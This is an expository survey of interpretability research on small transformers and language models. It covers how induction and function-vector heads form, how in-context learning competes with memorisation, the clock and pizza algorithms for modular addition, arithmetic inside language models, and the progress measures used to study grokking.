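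### Do induction heads turn into function-vector heads?

Induction heads might still contribute to few-shot learning indirectly, by developing into the function-vector heads that later carry it out. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared and kept rising long afterwards.

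Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for why some function-vector heads have high induction scores that fall during training. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a head learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, or the heads may implement several mechanisms at once, with their induction scores falling as the others account for more of their attention. They favour the first explanation, partly because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly impairs in-context learning. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so a head can evidently learn the function-vector mechanism without learning induction first.

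The HAPAX result also suggests that strong induction heads aren't a necessary stage, because function-vector heads formed with very few of them. It doesn't rule out a smaller role for induction heads, since some prefix matching remained. Training ended at step 19,900, soon after function-vector heads appear in Pythia, so induction heads could still affect how strong function-vector heads eventually become.

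## In-context learning against memorised answers: which one the data favour

A language model can predict "France" after "Paris," because the two words often occur together in its training text. If the prompt mentioned Paris, Texas, a few lines earlier, the model can use that to predict "Texas" instead. In a text about the French capital, reading the prompt and recalling the usual association give the same answer, so the model could learn to do either. Which one it learns depends partly on the training data. Researchers have studied this mostly with artificial data, because they can then write test prompts for which the two strategies give different answers.

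### Clusters, rare classes and skewed frequencies

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each character was a class with its own label and 20 drawings. A training sequence had eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. Labels stayed the same throughout training, so the model could memorise them. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight images came from the same class as the ninth, so the model could also copy the label from the prompt. Three more came from one other class, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating the most common label.

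To measure in-context learning, the team showed the model two unfamiliar characters and labelled them 0 and 1 at random. To measure in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the ninth image's class out of the prompt. They then varied five properties of the training data:

| Property | Effect on in-context learning | Found necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Burstiness (a larger share of bursty sequences) | Stronger | Yes |
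| Many classes, each of them rare | Stronger | Yes |
| Several possible labels for each class | Stronger | No |
| More variation among the images in a class | Usually stronger | No |
| Some classes much more common than others | Weaker | No |

Later papers summarise these results differently. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) calls variation within classes crucial, and *Contrast Matters* (2026) mentions burstiness and skewed frequencies but not the number of classes. The original paper claims only that burstiness and a large number of rare classes are both needed. Burstiness is necessary almost by design, because if eight images are drawn at random from 1,600 classes, the right class is among them only about 0.5% of the time, so the model rarely has anything useful to copy.

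Skewed class frequencies can lead a model both to memorise answers and to learn in context. In most of the experiments, models that learned to use the prompt memorised little, and vice versa. In a later experiment, the x-th most common of 12,800 classes had a frequency proportional to 1/x^α. With α = 0, all classes were equally common and the models learned only in context. With α = 1, which is roughly the skew of word frequencies in natural languages, the models still learned in context but also memorised the ten most common classes, which made up about 29% of the data, compared with 0.08% at α = 0. With stronger skew, in-context learning declined.

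The architecture mattered too. Recurrent networks with the same number of layers and parameters never learned in context from the same data.

### How memorised answers slow down induction

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* explains several of these effects with one formula. It adds a fourth parameter, for memorised associations, to the three that describe an induction head. The model receives pairs of tokens and must complete the last one. Common tokens have a usual partner that the model can memorise, while each rare token appears in only one sequence, so the model can find its partner only in the prompt.

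Let r be the share of questions about rare tokens, and v the share of common-token questions in which the prompt gives the token an unusual partner. Once the model has memorised the usual partners, the gradient that builds the induction head shrinks to a fraction

r + (1 − r)·v

of its previous size. The other questions no longer contribute, because the model already answers them correctly. With r = 0.2 and v = 0.1, the fraction is 0.28. If r and v are both zero, the induction head receives almost no gradient.

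Burstiness has the opposite effect, because the gradient is about b times as large when the relevant pair occurs b times in a long prompt. The theory therefore offers one reason why rare classes, changing labels and burstiness all helped in-context learning in the experiments of Chan and colleagues. Muşat and colleagues suggest that burstiness also helps because clustering brings related items closer together, which shortens the context the model effectively has to search.

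The proofs assume an attention-only transformer in which the output-value matrices are fixed and all the common pairs are interchangeable. In experiments, a two-layer model memorised first and developed the induction head later. That order may be specific to this setting, where a single parameter stores all the common pairs. When a network has to memorise thousands of separate images, in-context learning often comes first.

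### A chain with two symbols

Markov chains make it possible to write down exactly what each strategy should predict. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. A chain with the symbols A and B is fully described by how often B follows A and how often A follows B. Suppose a model has seen

A B A B A B A A B A

and must predict the next symbol. It could count single symbols. Six of the ten are A, so this method gives A a probability of 60%. It could also count pairs. The current symbol is A, and of the five earlier As, four were followed by B and one by A. If all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is

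P(next is j | current is i) = (c(i, j) + 1) / (N(i) + k)

where c(i, j) is how often j has followed i, N(i) is how often anything has followed i, and k is the number of symbols. This gives B a probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 71%. The two methods disagree about which symbol is more likely, and the pair counts are right to favour B.

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on such sequences, with two or three symbols. Every sequence came from a new random chain, so the models had no particular chain to memorise. At first the models gave all symbols the same probability. They soon began to predict from single-symbol counts and did so for a long time, then switched rapidly to pair counts. By the end, they had formed what the researchers call a statistical induction head, an induction circuit that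 averages over every symbol that followed an earlier copy of the current one. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues proved that training leads to a generalised version of this mechanism in a two-layer transformer when each symbol depends on several earlier ones.

The single-symbol stage probably delays learning to count pairs. Edelman and colleagues tested this by training models on chains whose single-symbol counts carry no information. With two symbols, for example, this happens when A is as likely to follow B as B is to follow A, since both are then equally common in the long run. These models learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original chains, although the new chains may also have been easier to learn from in other ways.

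### Four phases and the number of chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, made memorisation possible by drawing all the training sequences from a fixed set of K chains, with ten symbols each. A model can now use the prompt to recognise which chain it is seeing and then recall that chain's transition probabilities from its weights. This takes fewer symbols than estimating the probabilities from scratch, but it fails on new chains. The researchers used a two-layer transformer with MLPs and found four phases, each with its own circuit:

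| Phase | What the model does | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Predicts from single-symbol counts | The first attention layer averages over the prompt, and the first MLP turns the average into a prediction |
| G₂ | Predicts from pair counts | A statistical induction head |
| M₁ | Recognises the chain from single-symbol counts | The first attention layer averages over the prompt, and both MLPs use the average and the current symbol to recall the chain's probabilities |
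| M₂ | Recognises the chain from pair counts | The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the second MLP uses the average and the current symbol to make a prediction |

The researchers call the average in M₂ a task vector because it identifies the chain. When they patched the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another, the model predicted with the first chain's probabilities. The MLPs are essential to this circuit because, if the code for a pair were the sum of a code for each symbol, averaging would leave only the single-symbol counts.

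All the models began in G₁, and what happened next depended on K:

- **Below about 94 chains**, the model moved to M₁ and then gradually to M₂. It never learned to predict new chains from pair counts.
- **Between about 94 and 7,000 chains**, it jumped to G₂ and could predict new chains well, but with enough further training it drifted into M₂ and lost this ability.
- **Above about 7,000 chains**, it should stay in G₂ indefinitely.

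The boundary at K = 94 depends on whether the induction head or memorisation develops faster. The induction head takes about the same time to form whatever the value of K, while memorisation takes longer when there are more chains. Whichever circuit first predicts better gets more weight in the output, and the gradient for the other one shrinks. At K = 94, runs that differed only in their random seed either formed an induction head early or never did. Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the learning of previous-symbol attention, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the boundary. Giving the second MLP the identity of the chain, which made memorisation faster, raised the boundary about tenfold.

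The boundary at 7,000 seems to be a limit on how many chains the network can store. The evidence is less direct, because a model that hasn't yet memorised its chains might still do so later. The researchers found that the time models stayed in G₂ grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By this formula, a model with 6,300 chains stays there 25 times as long as one with 3,500. A separate estimate, from the share of chains that models memorised, put the limit at about 5,000. In a simplified version of the M₂ circuit, removing one hidden layer from the second MLP lowered the limit tenfold, while adding one to the first MLP hardly changed it. Both boundaries would therefore differ in a larger network.

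The analysis also found that a statistical quirk of the data can help the induction head start to form, even though the finished circuit doesn't need it. In a random ten-symbol chain, the chance of returning to the same symbol after two steps is about 10.8% on average, compared with 10% if the symbols were independent. This slight excess makes it useful to attend to the previous symbol even before the second layer can use that information. When the researchers removed the excess by resampling the second-to-last symbol of each sequence, attention to the previous symbol grew more slowly at first.

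### In-context learning that fades

The loss of generalisation between the two boundaries is an example of transience, in which in-context learning appears during training and later disappears. Chan and colleagues had seen in-context learning fade somewhat when part of their data was not bursty. That is easy to explain, since a model must memorise labels to answer questions the prompt doesn't help with.

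Singh and colleagues (2023) found that in-context learning also faded when every sequence was bursty and the prompt always contained the answer. The earlier experiments had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked. Singh and colleagues trained most of their models for up to 50 million steps, and memorised answers slowly replaced in-context learning while the training loss kept falling. This is the reverse of grokking, in which a network memorises first and generalises much later.

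More classes made in-context learning stronger and slowed its decline. Of two datasets with 256,000 different images each, the one with 12,800 classes of 20 images favoured in-context learning more than the one with 1,600 classes of 160, perhaps because each class appeared less often. A skew of α = 1 delayed both the peak and the decline, but with α = 2, in-context learning never appeared. Deeper models showed no consistent benefit.

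Penalising large weights kept in-context learning from declining for as long as the team trained, although memorisation then faded or never developed. Applying the penalty only to the MLPs or only to the image encoder also helped, but applying it only to attention did not. Earlier research suggests that MLPs store many memorised associations, so this result fits the idea that in-context learning and memorisation compete.

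### Strategies that share parts

Competition alone doesn't explain why in-context learning appears at all if another strategy eventually replaces it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a two-layer attention-only transformer and prompts that each contained two labelled images.

They first found that the final strategy wasn't pure memorisation. Suppose character X always had the label 24 in training, and Y had 25. The strategies give different answers to a new drawing of X:

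| Prompt | In-context learning | Pure memorisation | What the final model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 25, Y: 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Z: 24, Y: 25 | Guess | 24 | 24 |
| Z: 26, Y: 25 | Guess | 24 | Little better than guessing |

The final model used the memorised association between X and 24, but only to choose among labels in the prompt. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning. "Coopetition" in the paper's title is a business term for cooperation between rivals.

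Both strategies use the same second-layer heads, which attend to a label in the prompt and copy it, but they differ in the first layer. During in-context learning, the first-layer heads attend to the previous token, as in any induction circuit, and the second layer attends to a label that followed a similar image. Later in training, the first-layer heads attend to their own position instead, and the second layer matches the new image with the label itself.

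To test this, the team combined the first layer from each checkpoint with the second layer from the end of training. After the initial plateau, each hybrid behaved almost exactly like the original model at the same checkpoint, including when the original was still learning in context. The change of strategy must therefore have come from the first layer.

Sharing the second layer also helps in-context learning to form. When the researchers reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the model was stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from a model fully trained on the ordinary data. Because that layer had once been part of an in-context circuit, they repeated the test with models trained on data that in-context learning could not solve. Second layers taken from these models after about 10 to 32 million training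 sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones didn't. Once the memorising strategy had fully formed, switching to ordinary bursty data no longer produced in-context learning.

A simplified version of their mathematical model uses four numbers:

L = [(1 − abc)² + μ]·(1 − dbc)² + α·a²d²

Here b and c stand for the shared second layer, a for the first layer's role in in-context learning, and d for its role in the memorising strategy. The last term penalises having both a and d. The original model uses vectors and makes d eight times as long as the others, so d takes longer to learn. With μ = α = 0.1, in-context learning alone (a = b = c = 1, d = 0) has a loss of 0.1, while the memorising strategy alone (d = b = c = 1, a = 0) has a loss of zero. Training reaches the in-context solution first, but the gradient still makes d grow, and as d grows, a shrinks back to zero.

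If μ is zero, both solutions have zero loss and the faster one lasts. Singh and colleagues therefore changed the data so that in-context learning would work as well as the memorising strategy. In the original data, in-context learning has to match two different drawings of the same character, while the memorising strategy matches a drawing with a fixed label. They added to the prompt an exact copy of the drawing that the model had to label. In-context learning then lasted to the end of training. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model, where it had faded slowly with the original data.

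This result refines what Chan and colleagues found about variation within classes. Variation across the whole dataset helps in-context learning to appear because it makes memorisation harder, but variation between the example in the prompt and the item to be classified can cause in-context learning to fade because it makes the two harder to match. The new data kept 20 drawings of every character and removed only the mismatch between example and item within each sequence.

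### Evidence from ordinary text

Natural language has rare words, clustered repetition and skewed frequencies, so one would expect models to memorise common associations and rely on the prompt for rare ones. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) examines contexts that were rare in training but where models still predicted the next token well. In 61% of these cases, the current token had already appeared in the same text with the same continuation, compared with 11.2% elsewhere, which is consistent with that expectation. An induction head could make such predictions, but the comparison doesn't test whether one did.

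In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence from checkpoints of the masked-word model BERT. They trained linear probes to tell nouns from adjectives, then tested them on sentences like "The dog is happy" with random vectors in place of "dog" and "happy", so that only the context could reveal which was the noun. Accuracy rose sharply early in BERT's training and fell to chance by the end, and they saw a similar decline in Pythia-1.4B. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", the models' representations increasingly reflected a word's usual role rather than its position. The benefit of context also faded faster for common words than for rare ones, as one would expect from the experiments with artificial data.

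These probes measure how a model represents grammar, which is much narrower than learning a task from examples. A trained model may also fail on random vectors only because they differ from the token embeddings it was trained with. In small networks trained on an artificial version of the task, in-context learning often still worked with familiar tokens after it had stopped working with random ones. Periodically resetting the token embeddings during the first part of training prevented the failure on random tokens. With suitable settings, the networks then used memorised answers for common tokens and the context for rare and new ones.

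Burstiness itself is harder to test in real text. Aoyama and colleagues tracked induction heads in their repetition experiments, but not memorisation. *Contrast Matters* studied fine-tuning on real language tasks and varied how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the question. Similarity wasn't enough, because models tended to copy labels indiscriminately when the examples lacked contrast with one another. Chan and colleagues had included a second repeated class in their bursty sequences to prevent a similar shortcut.

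Few-shot learning has so far shown little sign of disappearing from large language models during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that it kept improving in the Pythia models long after induction heads had formed. In 2023, Singh and colleagues suggested that the many rare words and skewed frequencies of natural language may only postpone the decline, and that weight decay, which developers commonly use, may prevent it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train language models for much longer than usual, with and without weight decay.

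## Modular addition: an algorithm recovered from a trained network

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a twelve-hour clock, where p = 12, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1. Small transformers can learn this task from examples, and researchers have worked out the method they use in more detail than for almost any other learned behaviour.

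The task suits this kind of work because it has only p² questions, all with known answers, so researchers can run a network on every one. The network also receives the numbers as arbitrary tokens. Nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3, so the network has to learn any order among the numbers from the pattern of answers in the training data. Researchers first used the task to study grokking, or delayed generalisation.

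### The method, worked for 3 + 6

Take p = 7, so that 3 + 6 = 9 leaves a remainder of 2. The network gets there in three steps.

**Embedding.** The embedding places each number n on a circle, at the point (cos(2πkn/p), sin(2πkn/p)). The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times counting from 0 to p goes round the circle. With p = 7 and k = 1, each number is 51.4 degrees further round than the one before, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6 degrees.

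**Combination.** The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is 102.9 degrees after a full turn, the position of 2. The circle therefore takes care of the remainder. But the network has the coordinates of the points, not their angles, so it needs the trigonometric identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Here these give −0.22 and 0.97, the coordinates of 2.

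**Output.** The output weights compare this point with the position of every candidate answer c, and add up the results over all the frequencies:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over the frequencies k

For a single frequency, this is the dot product of two points on the circle, so fixed weights can compute it.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
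| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer, 2, scores 1 and its neighbours each score 0.62. The other frequencies arrange the numbers in a different order round the circle, so a wrong answer that is close to 2 on one circle is far from it on another. When the scores from all three frequencies are added, every wrong answer totals −0.5.

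For larger p, one frequency barely separates the correct answer from the closest wrong one. At p = 113, they score 1 and 0.998. A few of the 56 possible frequencies are enough to widen the gap. With equal weight on 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

### How researchers recovered the algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found those five frequencies in a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They had trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions for p = 113, and it answered nearly all the others correctly.

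The first clue was in the weights. The team split the embedding matrix into waves of different frequencies and found that only six had a noticeable size, five of which were used by later parts of the network. The weights from the MLP neurons to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Removing everything else changed these weights by less than 0.55%.

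The activations matched the identities. Along the output direction for cos(2π·14c/113), for example, the MLP produced

44.6 cos x cos y − 43.6 sin x sin y

where x and y are the angles of the two numbers at frequency 14. This is close to a multiple of cos(x + y), as the algorithm requires. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

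Nanda and colleagues then intervened on the network to test whether it depended on these patterns. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

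Few circuits in language models have passed tests this strict. The evidence is stronger for the embedding and the output than for the step in between, because a ReLU network can't multiply two numbers directly and can approximate the products in several ways.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock and described a rival. They trained one-layer transformers with p = 59, and in some of them they fixed the attention so that both numbers always received the same weight. Attention can then only average the two points. With w = 2πk/p, their midpoint is

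cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre. These lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name "pizza". To get from half the angle to the full angle, the MLP can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which needs only absolute values, and two ReLU neurons can compute one of those. The scores become

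score(c) = Σ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor is a weakness because it can make different answers indistinguishable. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. Using several frequencies can make up for a failure at one of them. For 3 + 6 with p = 7, the factor is only 0.22 at k = 1, but it is 0.90 at k = 2 and 0.62 at k = 3. Adding the three frequencies gives a score of 1.75 for the correct answer and 0.22 for the best wrong answer.

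The networks with fixed attention showed this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one network's embedding to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula explained 75%. The network's accuracy fell to 33%, and its errors depended on the difference between the two numbers. With three circles, its accuracy was 91%. An ordinary transformer reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy didn't depend on that difference.

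The team also varied how much of the learned attention a network kept. Networks that kept little used the pizza algorithm and those that kept more used the clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed more learned attention to use the clock. Since the task was the same throughout, the data can't have determined which algorithm a network used. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the team left the others largely unexplained.

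### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a number's remainders after division by a few small numbers can determine its remainder after division by a larger one. For example, if a whole number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

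A prime such as 59 can't be split up like this, but the network can do something similar. A neuron is active for a range of answers that are close together on its circle, and only the correct answer fits the ranges on all the circles. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. By the team's formula, six random frequencies at p = 113 are enough for a 90% chance that the correct answer leads by at least a tenth of the maximum score. A p ten times as large needs about two more. The number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically in trained clocks, pizzas and networks without attention.

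Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the pure clock doesn't arise in practice. They grouped the MLP neurons by frequency and examined the input to each group as a whole. In a true clock, the points for all pairs of numbers would lie on a circle. In Zhong and colleagues' published clock and pizza networks, the points filled a disc, as expected for a pizza, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the two types were almost indistinguishable by this measure.

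This is good evidence that attention doesn't do the multiplication on its own, contrary to the clock account. But the two published networks still behaved differently when reduced to a few circles. Whether they use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes, as with the XOR networks in the earlier section on circuits.

### How each neuron gets its frequency

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied how the frequencies arise in a two-layer network without attention. They trained a network of 512 neurons on every question for p = 23. After training, each neuron had a single frequency w. Its input weight from the number n followed the wave cos(wn + φ), and its output weight to the answer c followed cos(wc + ψ). The phases φ and ψ differed from neuron to neuron, but ψ was always twice φ.

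A neuron that squares its input shows why the phase doubles. It computes

[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)]²

which contains the term cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). Multiplying this by an output wave with phase 2φ gives cos(w(a + b − c)), the signal the algorithm needs, plus terms that still depend on φ. If the neurons' phases are spread evenly, the unwanted terms cancel. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among neurons that are each unreliable.

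The cancellation isn't perfect. If all frequencies are equally represented, then up to a constant factor, every answer gets a score of −1, the correct answer gets an extra p/2, and 2a and 2b each get an extra p/4. For 3 + 6 with p = 7, that gives 2.5 for the correct answer, 0.75 for 6 and 5 (the remainders of 3 + 3 and 6 + 6), and −1 for the rest. These false peaks come from the same dependence on a − b that weakens the pizza algorithm.

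ReLU works in place of a square because it too has an even part, a component that has the same value at x and −x. When the team replaced ReLU in the finished network with x² or the absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100%. With x or x³, which have no even part, accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of guessing.

Before training, each neuron's weights are a random mixture of all eleven frequencies. A frequency grows faster in a neuron if it starts larger and its phases are already close to the doubled relationship. He et al. call this a lottery because the random initial weights decide which frequency each neuron ends up with.

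A simplified equation shows why one frequency takes over. If m is the strength of a frequency whose phases are aligned, and λ is the weight decay, then early in training

rate of change of m = m² − λm

Without weight decay, strengths of 0.10 and 0.09 grow to 10 and 0.83 after 9.9 units of time, so the first goes from 11% larger than the second to 12 times as large. With weight decay of λ = 0.095, the first still grows, but the second shrinks towards zero. In a real network, this growth ends once the loss falls and the approximation no longer holds.

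### Why waves

The equation is a special case of one from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. They point out that the lottery analysis assumes the weights should be described as waves. They instead derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

A model trained on ordinary text first learns how often one word follows another. Such counts don't help with modular addition, because every answer is equally common after any given first number. The first useful statistic involves all three numbers. For each first number a, it is a table of how often each second number b occurs with each answer c. With p = 7 and a = 3, the table shifts every b by 3 modulo 7, pairing 0 with 3, 1 with 4 and so on, up to 6 with 2.

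Shifting a wave by any amount changes only its phase. The early gradient depends on the weights through these tables, so a wave in the weights can grow without becoming a different pattern, and waves of different frequencies barely affect one another. Any other pattern is a mixture of waves, which grow at different rates until one dominates.

For this task, the data make waves the natural building blocks but don't favour any particular frequency when p is prime. The initial weights determine which frequencies grow, weight decay helps eliminate the weak ones, and the architecture affects how the network combines them.

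Wang and colleagues also trained networks on data in which 10% of the answers were random. Theory predicts that this weakens the useful part of the gradient by about 10% on average without changing its form. With a suitable amount of weight decay, the network learned the rule without fitting the random answers, but with no weight decay it memorised the training data and failed on new questions. The same method predicted the patterns that form when a network learns XOR instead of addition. The theory assumes small initial weights and covers the start of training, so it explains the finished network less well than it explains which patterns begin to grow.

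### Other architectures and operations

Waves appear in several kinds of network, though to different degrees. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) compared embeddings from three networks trained with p = 97. In a transformer, five frequencies contained 98.5% of the embedding's energy (the sum of its squared values). In two networks without attention, the top five contained about 75%. Manir and Rupa suggest that attention favours a sparser solution.

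The comparison is weak evidence for this. It used one training run per network, and the transformer had a different optimiser and far stronger weight decay. One of the transformer's five frequencies was zero, which gives every number the same value and so can't help tell them apart.

Networks trained on other operations show different patterns. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that a few frequencies often dominate after training on addition. After training on multiplication, the clearer pattern is that the waves are mostly sines or mostly cosines. According to the paper, an exact analysis may not be possible for every operation, because some have no known formula like the one for addition.

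### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from text, where sums do not wrap around at a fixed p, but they still represent numbers partly as waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100. The models represent each number as what the researchers call a helix, which combines a straight line that records the number's approximate size with circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

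Patching experiments in GPT-J tested whether the model uses a helix to represent each number. Restoring the model's full activation for the first number raised the score of the correct answer by 8.3. Patching in a fitted helix with nine parameters raised it by 7.2, while a polynomial with as many parameters raised it by 3.1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine these into a helix for the sum, which later layers turn into an answer.

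Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm. A helix for the sum isn't enough to show this, since the pizza algorithm also ends with a point at the angle of a + b. The helix was a poorer description of what the models used for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. Nikankin and colleagues argue instead that models add using many separate rules, each carried out by particular neurons. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because a neuron that responds to every tenth sum follows a simple rule on its own but can also be one part of a wave.

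In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this rather than move six steps around a circle, even though language models represent the months as a circle.

Patching provided the main evidence. Transferring the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. In the other direction, patching from a month question into an addition prompt produced the ordinary sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never a month. The circle of months was present at the word "August". At the last token, it was missing in layer 18, where the addition takes place, and appeared only in layers 22 to 25. This supports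 the earlier warning that a circle in a model's activations doesn't show that the model calculates with it.

The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, and keeping only these neurons in the layer's MLP left it at 86%. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group calculates the sum for its own period. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons with period 2, which separate odd sums from even ones, the model's predictions shifted towards neighbouring answers. The reason can be seen in the worked example, where the answer is 14 and the wrong answer 13 scores 0.998 with a period of 100 alone, but −1 with a period of 2.

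The team studied only one model in this detail and didn't work out how it converts 14 to February. That conversion seems to be a weak point, because the model often had the right sum internally when it output the wrong month.

The periods a network learns also reflect its training data. A network trained only on remainders for p = 113 can learn any frequencies, but language models tend to learn periods of 2, 5 and 10, which fit the decimal system. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found peaks at these periods in transformers, recurrent networks and simple word embeddings. A simple linear classifier could read a number's remainder from the activations of only some of these models, so a peak doesn't guarantee that the remainder can be read this way.

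Whether they did depended on the data, architecture, optimiser and tokeniser. Models could learn the more usable features from general text, through the words and other numbers that occur near a number. They could also learn them from training on addition, but only when the numbers were split into several tokens. This may be because each token of a long sum is a remainder. If every token holds three digits, for example, the last token of the answer is the sum modulo 1,000.

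## Grokking: why generalisation can arrive long after memorisation

Grokking occurs when a network starts to generalise to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Until then, it gets almost all the training examples right but does hardly better than chance on unseen ones. Researchers usually study grokking with modular arithmetic. They know which algorithm the finished networks use, so they can check whether it is already developing while test accuracy is still poor.

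### One run in numbers

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations such as modular addition and division. In their main example, the network trained on half of all the divisions modulo 97:

| Training steps | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | Near chance (about 1%) |
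| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | Only starting to rise |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The loss on unseen questions (the test loss) fell at first, rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 as the network became more confident in wrong answers, and then fell again. Researchers had already seen this pattern, called double descent, in other networks. Double descent describes only the shape of the test loss, and accuracy may change little along the way. Grokking requires a long delay between good training accuracy and good test accuracy. In ordinary slow learning the two rise together, as they did when the same networks had more training data.

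The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. On a task about combining permutations, when the training set contained 25% to 30% of the questions, removing one percentage point made generalisation take 40% to 50% longer. At that rate, networks trained on 25% of the questions would need five to eight times as many steps to generalise as those trained on 30%, even though networks generally fitted the smaller training sets slightly faster. Generalisation isn't inevitable. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the questions.

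### Gradual change behind a sudden curve

A progress measure is a number computed from a network's internals that tracks a mechanism as it forms. Nanda and colleagues built two such measures from the five frequencies they had found in their trained modular-addition network.

- **Restricted loss** keeps only those frequencies in the network's output. It measures how well the general algorithm works on its own.
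- **Excluded loss** removes those frequencies and measures the loss on the training questions. It measures how well the memorised answers work without the algorithm.

Computing both for earlier stages of training revealed three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
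| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Flat | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the long middle phase, the network's answers barely changed, but it increasingly used the general algorithm, even for questions it had memorised. The sudden improvement came only in the last phase, when weight decay removed the memorised solution.

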